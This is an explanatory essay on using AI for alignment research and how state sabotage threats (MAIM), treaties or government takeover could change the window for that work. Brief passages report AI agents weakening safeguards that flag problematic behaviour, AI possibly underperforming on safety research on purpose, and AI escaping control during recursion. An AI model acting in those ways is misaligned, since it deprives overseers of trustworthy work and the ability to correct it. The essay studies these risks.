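# State rivalry, sabotage and government takeover during AI-assisted alignment research

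## The period when AI can help with alignment, and how states could change it

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and on checking that they do. Some of it shapes what a system tries to do, and some is closer to supervision, such as monitoring a system's actions or reading its written reasoning for signs of cheating. Until recently people did nearly all of this work, but AI systems now do a growing part of it. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* describes automating safety research as the main plan of many AI companies.

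The plan to use AI for alignment research depends on timing. There may be a period, called the alignment window, when AI is useful for this research but cannot yet cause a catastrophe. Before then, AI systems cannot do the research. Later systems could overpower people, so it would be dangerous to rely on their help until someone had made them trustworthy, which is the problem their developers wanted help with.

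Governments have reasons to interfere with the period when AI can help with alignment. A state that fears a rival's AI project might damage the project or negotiate a limit that binds both sides. A state that hosts leading AI companies might take control of them or turn their computers to military work. Each of these acts would change how much alignment research gets finished before AI becomes dangerous, sometimes in an unexpected direction.

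### Why some researchers want to rely on the window

In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) calls this window a "sweet spot" and gives it two conditions. The best AI systems must be capable enough to radically improve humanity's ability to handle the alignment problem, if people can get them to use that capability. Those systems must also be unable to take power from humanity, given the precautions people have taken. People have some control over the second condition. Better monitoring or tighter computer security widens the window by leaving a system of a given ability fewer ways to do harm.

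Carlsmith argues for using this period by contrasting two feedback loops. In one, AI systems help to build more capable successors, which do the same in turn. In the other, AI systems that people can already use safely help to make their successors safe, and those successors contribute better safety work. If capability research can draw on huge amounts of AI labour while alignment research still waits on a few hundred human experts, the capability loop will outrun the safety loop, and people will end up with systems they cannot control unless they hold development back for a long time. Carlsmith doubts that anyone will manage such a long pause, so he concludes that giving up on AI help now would be foolish.

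Carlsmith also argues that if the world can manage only a limited amount of restraint, a pause while AI can help with alignment is more useful than an earlier one, because AI systems can work on the problem during the pause. He does not treat this as decisive. Early restraint might make later restraint easier, since governments and companies would have practised it, and he grants that people are right to distrust a plan to advance quickly and stop just before AI becomes too dangerous. States can restrain companies from outside through a treaty or a credible threat of sabotage, and the value of that restraint for alignment depends heavily on how capable AI is when it takes effect.

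The window may not exist, or may not help. Carlsmith notes that AI might become dangerous before it becomes very useful for safety, that progress might be so fast that the window is too short to matter, or that people might fail to get good safety work out of systems that could do it. At least as of early 2024, by his account, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long worked on alignment, held that humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of intelligence and should first find ways to make people smarter. If they are right, there is no window for a state to protect, and a government could help only by stopping AI development for a very long time.

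### How much research AI does now

AI research labour is research work done by AI systems. It is limited mainly by computing power, since a company with more chips can run more copies of the same model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates how well this labour is performed by coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code over many steps. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents working without human intervention completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

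Those averages combine tasks with very different success rates. From August to mid-October, the agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents. Some of the improvement since March could therefore have come from people learning which tasks suit an agent.

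The volume of work has grown quickly too. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) put agent effort at 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the company's research organization. By October, the average was 5.7 agent workdays a day per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Running time is a poor guide to quality, though, and OpenAI's staff complained in interviews about the agents' research judgment. People still set the priorities, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data needed at least one human intervention.

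Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports a similar result using a different measure. Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported for Reuters that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from about 1% early in the year. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise states that AI has not yet reached the stage some writers call intelligence recursion, in which it can design and build its own successor without people.

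METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up AI research. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration, and the estimate drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The estimate also needs care here because it covers only well-defined tasks, and a good deal of alignment research is poorly defined.

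On this evidence, AI can probably already help with routine alignment work, such as running experiments and watching for faults, but nobody knows at what point this period will end. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief scientist has also called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose safety rules, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

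### What a state could do to it

A state could end the period when AI can help with alignment. An attack might damage a project so badly that its alignment work never resumes, or a government might order its developers to go straight past the level at which AI becomes dangerous. A state could also shorten the period without ending it. Fear of a rival might speed up capability research, or a change of management might waste months by leaving alignment researchers without access to their models.

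Lengthening the period when AI can help with alignment requires limiting AI capability while the research continues. The usual proposal is a capability ceiling, a level that states do not exceed because they fear sabotage or have agreed not to. A state could also keep the period the same length but redirect the AI labour, so that the same models on the same chips look for flaws in enemy software instead of studying alignment.

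Computing power is easy to redirect because it has so many uses. OpenAI's September report contains a small example. In August the company restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in one type of training and experimentation fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved other work onto the idle chips, and growth in the use of other models offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI chose this restriction itself, for safety reasons, and the chips stayed in research, but they would be just as adaptable if a defence ministry wanted them for something else.

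One act can have several of these effects at once. Sabotage that destroys a data centre delays dangerous AI, which lengthens the window in calendar time, but it also destroys machines that alignment researchers were using.

### A rough way to count

A simple product helps to keep the effects apart:

useful alignment hours = monthly AI research hours × share given to alignment × usable fraction × months

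The usable fraction is the share of the output that is good and trustworthy enough to build on. All the numbers in the table are invented to show how the parts fit together, and they are not forecasts.

| Case | Monthly hours | Share | Usable fraction | Months | Useful hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100,000 | 10% | 0.5 | 12 | 60,000 |
| Ceiling doubles the time | 100,000 | 10% | 0.5 | 24 | 120,000 |
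| Mobilization cuts the share | 100,000 | 2% | 0.5 | 12 | 12,000 |
| Takeover costs three months and lowers quality | 100,000 | 10% | 0.4 | 9 | 36,000 |

Because the terms multiply, extra time helps only to the extent that alignment research continues during it. If a ceiling doubles the number of months but the government also halves the share that goes to alignment, the total is back at 60,000. The same happens if sabotage doubles the number of months by destroying half the computing power.

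The 10% share is close to what little evidence exists. Anthropic began publishing how it divides its computing power in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12%. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability work. Shares this small can rise much further than they can fall. A government that raised the share from 10% to 20% would gain as many useful hours as one that doubled the length of the window. OpenAI has recently increased its safety and alignment work, which rose 77% from January to September by the company's count of workweeks. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI linked the rise to new hires, staff transfers and the aftermath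 of a security incident in July.

The usable fraction is much harder to estimate, and it is the main target of critics of automated alignment research. Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, two writers on alignment, have raised a worry that *Training AI to do alignment research* summarizes as "garbage-in, garbage-out". The worry is that people want AI's help because they do not know how to do the research, so they cannot train a model to do it well, and the model will repeat their mistakes. Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* (2025) gives a partial answer. He is more hopeful about research that people can check by experiment or by formal methods, and he thinks progress there would help with the conceptual research that people find harder to judge. A reader commenting on his follow-up essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, was less sure. The commenter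 argued that revenue and other objective measures can ultimately show whether capability research is working, while only fallible human judgment can do so for alignment. Capability research may therefore be easier to automate, however hard people try.

AI systems could lower the fraction by acting in bad faith as well as by doing bad work. Carlsmith worries that they might deliberately do worse at safety research than at other tasks. The problem is visible even without assuming this. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

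The account has two serious limits. It treats all hours as equal, although an hour of work by a stronger model is worth more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that models improve halfway through the baseline year and each hour then counts double. The year now yields the equivalent of 90,000 of the original hours. A ceiling that held AI at the weaker level for 24 months would still yield 120,000, a gain of a third rather than a doubling. If the ceiling came at the stronger level and added the same 12 months, the total would be 210,000. This illustrates Carlsmith's point about timing, but the calculation leaves out the risk that comes with a later ceiling, since stronger models are also closer to being dangerous.

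The other limit is that more hours may not solve some problems. If alignment needs an idea that current systems cannot produce or that people cannot recognise, 120,000 useful hours may achieve no more than 12,000. If the decisive results come early, a period that a state cuts short may still be long enough.

People disagree about which effects of state involvement would dominate. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed regime in which states sabotage any rival's bid for unilateral AI dominance, expect the fear of attack to limit AI capabilities and so lengthen the period when AI can help with alignment. Critics expect the threats to fail, or the attacks to cause only a short delay while risking war. Others want the United States and China to agree on limits, which could add months without sabotage but requires each side to trust the other or verify its compliance. People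 also disagree about government takeover of AI companies. Some want the security and central control that a state could bring, while others fear that alignment researchers would quit and that the military would take the AI labour for its own uses. Much of the disagreement is about what governments believe about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because a government that thinks it is distant has little reason to sabotage rivals, negotiate limits or take over companies.

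## The case that threats of sabotage would hold AI below a dangerous level

A government that expects superintelligence soon can stop a rival from building it first by damaging the rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if the leading states can all do this to one another, none will dare to pull far ahead. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear attack during the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang led the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared in March 2025.

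*Superintelligence Strategy* favours continued AI development. It combines deterrence with keeping weaponizable AI away from terrorists and building up a state's own chip industry and military use of AI. Companies could keep selling and improving AI products, and states would threaten only projects that looked like a bid for dominance. MAIM would therefore leave a great deal of AI research labour available, which is why it matters for alignment.

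### Why a rival's superintelligence would look like a threat to survival

A state that builds superintelligence could dominate its rivals if it keeps control of it, and endangers every country if it loses control. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* presents this dilemma as the core of the argument, because rivals have a reason to intervene either way. Even an official who thinks runaway AI is science fiction can fear a foreign government that fully controls a superintelligence.

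Hendrycks and colleagues expect such a government to develop "superweapons", including some that might cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent. They call the result a strategic monopoly. Other writers speak of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, give missile defences, new kinds of drone and highly destructive cyberweapons as examples, but they emphasise speed more than any one weapon. A state with far better AI would keep inventing and fielding new weapons faster than anyone else could respond.

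Promises of good behaviour would not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that an American assurance to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not comfort Russia. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article in TIME, argues that if Beijing were about to reach superintelligence first, Washington might well threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, so Americans should expect Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin to do the same to them.

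AI may not be able to cancel a nuclear deterrent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that nuclear states could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They add that a mistaken fear of a first strike could still make states quick to act in a crisis. The argument for MAIM can likewise survive Fearon's doubt, because it depends on governments believing that a rival's superintelligence would threaten their survival, and that belief could be mistaken.

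### Why the authors single out intelligence recursion

The United States and China may be only months apart in AI, and a lead of a few months does not ordinarily let one great power dominate another. Intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors, could change that. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Multiplying the two numbers gives the labour of a million researchers, but this overstates the gain, because experiments take time to run on a computer however fast the researcher thinks. The argument requires much less than a millionfold gain. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that recursion could fit a decade of AI development into a year, which would leave a rival that started a few months behind many years behind by the end.

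Recursion is also the paper's main concern about loss of control, which it treats as "the default" outcome if recursion is fast. Human supervisors could not follow research at that pace, and the AI systems would have wide freedom to design what came next. Competition makes this worse because leaders will accept more risk. A government that believes its enemy is about to win may go ahead with a project it would otherwise have rejected as reckless.

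Both of a rival's fears are therefore about recursion, which makes it a natural red line, meaning a stated activity that would trigger retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja say disruption would clearly be warranted if a rival had a huge fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation on their own. They also say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would give other states a chance to respond.

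A rival could state this line more easily than it could tell when a company had crossed it. According to Anthropic's figures, Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision. A company could raise that share to nine tenths over a year or two without recursion beginning on any particular day. A rival would have to decide at some point during that rise that the activity it feared was under way.

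### How the threat would restrain both sides

The argument also requires that AI projects be easy to damage, and Hendrycks and Khoja give several reasons to think they are. Frontier AI needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax. The supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough that a powerful state could block it for months or years. A developer could try to fix these weaknesses, but that would take money and time away from its research, and it would fall behind competitors that did not try.

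The authors arrange states' possible responses as an escalation ladder, a sequence of increasingly severe steps. The first step is espionage, which a government uses to learn what its rival is doing. The second is covert sabotage, which spoils or slows a project without an open attack. Overt cyberattacks come next, followed by physical strikes on data centres, though the authors doubt that strikes would be necessary. In the worst case, a state could threaten things unrelated to AI and move into a wider conflict. The lower steps let a government show that it is serious while both sides can still back down.

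An example with invented numbers shows how this could deter a state. Suppose a bid for dominance costs 100 units, the prize is worth 1,000, and the project has an even chance of success if nobody interferes. The bid is worth 500 on average, so an ambitious government makes it. If rivals could stop nine out of ten such projects, the average value would fall to 50, less than the cost, and the government would do better to keep its money. The rivals deter it by making the prize very hard to reach, not by punishing it. If the same is true on the other side, neither government expects to gain by rushing, and each has less reason to fear that the other will rush.

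Hendrycks and colleagues favour deterrence partly because they reject the alternatives. They think a hands-off policy would let anyone obtain dangerous AI, and that a moratorium would fail because there would be no way to check that states were complying. They are especially critical of a US attempt at monopoly. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China would notice such a project and would not wait for it to succeed.

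### What they take from nuclear deterrence

The main idea borrowed from nuclear strategy is that vulnerability can keep the peace. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. Each side accepted that the other could destroy it, because a country with a good shield might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to treat AI projects similarly. A developer that buried its data centres and sealed them against attack would look as if it were preparing for recursion, and its rivals might decide to strike before it finished.

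Several other conditions follow from the same aim:

- Each state should make its escalation ladder clear, so that a rival does not mistake a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war.
- Developers should build large data centres away from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people and be less likely to spread.
- States should distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable uses of AI, so that nobody attacks a data centre that merely runs consumer products.
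- States should open their projects to inspection, perhaps with AI systems doing some of the inspecting, so that rivals do not have to rely on spies.

MAIM differs greatly from nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, a country that suffers a nuclear attack destroys the attacker in return, whereas under MAIM a state acts before its rival has attacked anyone, to stop the rival from acquiring the means to dominate. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to US efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM is also meant to be shorter-lived than nuclear deterrence, which has lasted for generations. The authors hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

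One of these conditions conflicts with the rest of the strategy, which also calls for AI companies to guard their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) closely enough that terrorists cannot steal them. A company would therefore need good protection against theft while staying exposed to sabotage by foreign governments. This is possible, because a company can secure its files without putting its data centers underground. But a rival that sees security improving quickly may not know whether it is meant to stop theft or sabotage. Tighter security also helps keep AI systems from escaping, which widens the alignment window that MAIM is supposed to protect.

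### A description, and also a proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, and that their paper does not advocate attacks. The first claim is plausible if it means only that AI projects are exposed and that rival states have the tools to damage them. But deterrence also requires each government to know what the other will not tolerate, and on this point Hendrycks and colleagues are making recommendations rather than describing the current situation.

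They are open about it elsewhere. In the TIME article they predict that MAIM *will* become the default regime. They urge the United States to make clear that a rival's superintelligence project would provoke retaliation, and to expand its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* describes the paper as "a call to action". So they recommend preparing to attack and telling rivals so, though they don't recommend attacking anyone today. A government whose threat succeeds never has to carry it out, but it must be willing to.

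No one can yet point to a case in which MAIM restrained a state. AI systems cannot yet do all of the research without people, so no developer has been in a position to stop short of recursion out of fear of sabotage. Rendall and colleagues also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, Chinese restraint so far is not evidence that Beijing fears sabotage.

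### How a ceiling could give alignment research more time

If the threats work and states stop short of recursion, companies would still run AI systems good enough to help with research, and AI able to overpower people would arrive later. This would increase the number of months in the product from the previous section. The number of research hours in each month might also rise, because the authors want states to build more chips, and more chips can run more copies of the same model. In the invented example, a ceiling that doubled the window gave 120,000 useful alignment hours. If new chips also raised the average month from 100,000 research hours to 150,000, the total would be 180,000.

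Hendrycks and colleagues state some of the steps in this argument. They say that AI systems must themselves research better safeguards, and in their conclusion they look forward to a slow recursion supervised by several states instead of the sudden one they fear. Together with the hope that MAIM will hold for some years, these statements suggest a period in which states hold back while AI helps to make the next step safe. But it is an inference that this would produce a longer alignment window with plenty of AI research labour, and that companies would spend the extra time on alignment. Threats of sabotage give a company a reason to avoid recursion, but not to move chips from product development to alignment research.

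The missing reasoning is closer to Carlsmith's in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He argues that even if AI systems do most or all of the alignment work, it still matters how much time they have. He sees making room for that work as the key goal of restraining AI capabilities, and he expects the first few years of restraint to be the most valuable. At a glance, MAIM seems to him "dangerously unstable", partly because it depends on countries failing to develop good defences against sabotage. But he grants that it has a serious advantage over a treaty, because it could grow out of existing rivalries without anyone organizing it.

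Carlsmith also gives a rough test of whether delay is worthwhile. He considers an ideal case in which restraint works perfectly and has no side effects, so the only harm from delay is that people go on facing other dangers that a safe superintelligence might have removed. He puts the average person's risk of death at 0.75% a year and the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at 0.1% a year. On those figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on which of the two dangers one counts. He thinks alignment research could quite easily achieve this for at least a few years.

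MAIM is far from the ideal case because it works by keeping states ready to attack each other. If that readiness added half a percentage point a year to the risk of a catastrophic war (an invented figure), alignment research would have to reduce the risk from AI by an extra half point a year for the delay to break even. The delay may still be worthwhile if the risk from AI is high and falling fast, but it isn't if companies spend the extra years on products.

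The authors' argument also does not show that capability would stay roughly fixed during this period. A ban on recursion would not limit how capable AI can become, because people who direct AI assistants could go on making better models, as they do now. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of sabotage will push a determined rival towards less risky methods of development. If it does, MAIM would slow the rise of AI capabilities more than cap it. The alignment window would last longer, but capabilities would keep rising towards the level that ends it.

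### Where the ceiling would have to be

A ceiling on AI capabilities helps alignment research only if it is high enough for AI to be useful in that research and low enough to keep AI from becoming dangerous.

States could easily set the ceiling on AI capabilities too low. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a regime in which threats of sabotage keep AI capabilities low and each state restrains itself to avoid provoking the others. According to Carlsmith, the institute's leaders think that people with enhanced intelligence must make great progress on alignment before AI can safely give much help with it. A low ceiling suits that view, but it is less useful to anyone who plans to rely on AI research labour. A nervous government might attack at the first sign of automated research, and its rivals would respond by keeping well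 away from the systems that alignment researchers most want to use, leaving human experts to do most of the work for years.

The ceiling could also be too high. Governments that worry about dominance will pay most attention to the military balance, and they may not become alarmed before AI can escape human control. The point at which AI can escape depends on technical matters such as how well a company monitors its models. A state might tolerate a rival's system for years because it posed no obvious military threat and people were still directing the research, even though the system was already too capable to contain.

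Recursion may be a better place for the line than either of these worries suggests. A system must be a very good researcher to carry out AI research without people, so models just short of that point should be able to help with alignment. *AI for AI safety* gives this some support, since Carlsmith expects systems in his "sweet spot" to be capable enough to drive rapid progress in AI capabilities too, if people apply them to it. But a state that stopped just below the ceiling could then begin recursion by giving new instructions to models it already has. Its rivals would have to know what the models were doing from week to week, because counting data centres or testing finished models would not be enough.

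Better algorithms would make this harder over time. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would take a little over two years to match a leader that had stopped improving, and a project with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. The rate might fall if states restricted research, or rise if AI systems sped it up. Unless it fell a long way, more and smaller data centres would become capable of the forbidden activity each year, and rivals would have to find and threaten all of them.

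### When alignment research looks like a bid for dominance

The last condition is that alignment work must not provoke an attack. Suppose a company sets thousands of AI agents to work on alignment. The agents propose ideas, train experimental models, test them and use the results to plan the next round. A foreign intelligence agency would see a large data centre, heavy use of power and AI systems doing AI research with few people involved. This closely matches the description of recursion, and the agency might have only hours or days of stolen records to help it judge what the work is for.

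Alignment research does partly resemble capabilities research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant, and some people oppose alignment research during a pause because they fear it would lead to capabilities breakthroughs. Carlsmith takes this concern seriously, but he would still prefer a form of restraint that allows alignment research to stopping everything.

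Success at alignment might not calm a rival either. The case for sabotage threats starts from a dilemma in which other states fear both a superintelligence that escapes control and one that obeys its owner. Alignment research reduces only the first danger. China might find an American company that had secretly solved alignment more threatening than one that had not, because the United States would have lost its best reason to hold back. Sharing the results would help, since China could then use the same methods and would know that American restraint did not depend on alignment being unsolved. Carlsmith thinks countries could share these results more easily than the evidence needed to approve more powerful systems, although safety findings can also give away commercial and military secrets.

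Under the condition about acceptable uses, states could protect alignment research by agreeing to permit it, open it to inspection and require people to approve each new training run. Today's research would probably qualify, since AI agents still need human help with many of their longer tasks. Protecting the research becomes harder as the agents improve, because each reduction in human involvement lets them produce alignment research faster but also brings the project closer to the activity that rivals have threatened to attack.

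## The case that threats of sabotage would fail

A threat of sabotage deters a rival only if several conditions hold at once. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies a checklist based on academic research on deterrence. The state making the threat must be able to say where its red line is and see when a rival crosses it, and the rival must have no way to reach its goal without crossing it. The state also needs the means and the will to attack. The rival must care about losses, and must stand to lose more from an attack than it hopes to gain. MIRI concludes that MAIM has trouble with most of these conditions. In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja replied to several critics who had raised similar objections, and some of their replies succeed.

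### A red line that is hard to place

Companies hand research over to AI gradually, which makes it hard to use recursion as a red line. MIRI warns of "salami slicing", in which a state moves towards a forbidden goal in steps so small that no single step seems to justify an attack. It is also hard to say which steps count. A model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too, even if its developer didn't intend that. Developers cannot reliably predict how capable their next model will be, and they can make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools. A foreign government has to judge all this from a distance, and if it waits until AI systems are doing the research unaided, it has very little margin for error.

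Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line can deter without being precise. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear force. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, but no rival has used one to take down the US power grid. Laws that use words such as "reasonable" also affect what people do. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threshold as vague as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI) would achieve little. But they think governments could start from a rough line and clarify it in talks. If the talks failed, a government could use a mild act of sabotage to show its rival that it had gone too far.

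Karl Mueller, of the research organization RAND, gives this some support in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). An explicit line can make a threat more credible, but it also shows an opponent how far it can safely go. Leaders also dislike rigid commitments, and Mueller notes that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats over the past decade.

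So vagueness alone would not defeat MAIM, but Hendrycks and Khoja's examples are easier cases than AI. If a cyberattack blacked out the grid, everyone would know about the blackout, and the main uncertainty would be how Washington would respond. That kind of uncertainty can make a rival cautious. A court deciding whether someone acted reasonably can hear witnesses and examine documents. But a government that has forbidden recursion may not know whether it is happening, and could attack the wrong project or miss the right one.

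### Two data centres with the same power draw

Suppose a country has two new data centres, each drawing 300 megawatts. One runs a coding assistant for paying customers. The other runs thousands of copies of the same model, which are designing and testing their successor. Satellite images would show similar buildings, cooling equipment and power lines at both sites, and the purchase records would list the same chips.

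A spy with access to the networks could learn more, because the customer site probably exchanges more data with the outside world and gets busier during working hours. But the operator could fake that traffic, or run both jobs in both buildings and give the researchers' agents whatever chips the customers leave idle at night. Even stolen records of what the models are doing might mislead, because AI agents write and test code at both sites. The important differences are what the code is for and whether a person decides what to try next.

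*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) treats this difficulty as an arms control problem. Other countries can see data centres and their power supplies, but to find out what a company uses a data centre for, they need its logs, or chips that can provide cryptographic proof of what they have run. Each step that gives inspectors more confidence may also expose commercial or military secrets. A country that expects its lead to last has little reason to accept such inspections.

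Even a good test would produce many false alarms, because ordinary data centres would greatly outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has 50 large sites and one of them is running automated research. An intelligence agency recognises that site 90% of the time and wrongly flags each ordinary site 10% of the time. It would flag about five ordinary sites on average, so a flagged site would have only about a 16% chance of being the right one. To be 90% sure of a flagged site, the agency would have to cut its false alarms to about one ordinary site in 500.

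*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, gives examples of both kinds of error. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. Or it might watch the chips closely and miss a new model design that needs fewer of them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had built with much less infrastructure than American companies were using, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. An agency watching the United States would also have to follow many companies, since the essay counts at least a dozen there working on frontier models, some with several sites.

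Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, and that without MAIM governments would know just as little and probably be more frightened. This is a fair defence against the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but it does not make the threat more effective, because a government that cannot detect recursion cannot reliably punish it.

Their more useful reply is that deterrence gives states a reason to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to make its threat credible and a credible threat to get inspections. A state may be able to get around this, since security at AI companies is poor enough that spies could supply the first evidence, which the state could use to press for inspections. A commenter defending MAIM beneath Wildeford and Delaney's critique, discussed below, makes nearly the same point.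 The commenter says limited visibility does not seem to be a problem while security is terrible and there are few frontier data centres, but states will eventually have to deal with it. If so, states need to agree on inspections before AI companies improve their security, which the companies have good reasons to do anyway.

MAIM also works best if recursion is abrupt enough for rivals to notice and slow enough for them to stop. Some critics think recursion could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, not the months or years that Hendrycks and Khoja expect, so a rival might discover the project only after it had succeeded. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr instead expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no moment stands out as the time to attack.

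This objection has the weakest reply of all. MIRI's solution is to draw the line earlier, at things that are easier to see, such as factories for advanced chips or large concentrations of computing power. That would make monitoring practical, but MIRI intends such a regime to prevent advanced AI altogether, and a limit that low on AI capabilities would leave alignment researchers with little AI help.

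### Sabotage that causes only a delay

A state that detects recursion must still be able to stop it, and MIRI doubts that covert sabotage could. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and go back to an earlier saved copy. In the tabletop exercises that the MIRI author had seen, teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides slowed down but kept going. These exercises are weak evidence because the sample is small and people guess at the effects of attacks, but they do show how sabotage could become a routine setback in AI research.

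Mazarr argues that in an open attack, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Mueller, made the same argument shortly after the MAIM proposal appeared.

The hypothetical bid for dominance in the previous section shows why the threat of delay might not deter a government. The bid cost 100 units for an even chance at a prize worth 1,000, and it was not worth making against rivals who could block nine out of ten such projects. If sabotage instead adds 100 to the cost and lowers the chance of success from 50% to 40%, the bid is worth 400 on average and costs 200, so an ambitious government still makes it. Rehman and his colleagues argue that a government that gives up its project in response to a threat has lost the project, which is about the worst that sabotage could have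 done to it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. A state that presses on must spend heavily to protect its project, which leaves less for research. If it ignores repeated warnings and refuses to negotiate, other governments will have good evidence of its intentions and can consider what Hendrycks and Khoja call "sober next steps". They doubt any government that foresaw this response would pursue superintelligence whatever the consequences.

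The reply is right that delay has some value, especially for alignment research, which could use the time. But it replaces the original claim, that no state would dare to make a bid, with a weaker form of deterrence. The sober next steps are presumably attacks on more than the AI project. MIRI expects this shift because a threat that can only slow a project has to be backed by a threat to punish the rival in other ways. Threats of that kind would carry a much greater risk of war.

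Mazarr's count of targets matters less if a rival wants to restrain a single company that has begun recursion. The rival would need to disrupt only that company's work, and a few very large sites might do most of it. But a trained model is easy to copy. If an attack destroyed one data centre, the company could load the same model weights onto chips elsewhere, including chips that had been serving customers. OpenAI moved much of its research to other models within about a week when it restricted Astra, and a government that believed it was close to superintelligence would have a stronger reason to hurry. Whether an attack could stop one project therefore depends on how many suitable chips the owner has left, and the United States has a great many.

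### Attacks without a known attacker

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney compare MAIM with the conditions that made nuclear deterrence reliable. A country under nuclear attack can see the missiles coming, knows who launched them, and can be confident that its own weapons will survive to strike back. Wildeford and Delaney find most of these conditions missing or doubtful in AI. They particularly emphasize attribution, the problem of working out who carried out an attack. An advanced AI system could imitate another country's coding style and methods, leaving the victim unsure whom to punish.

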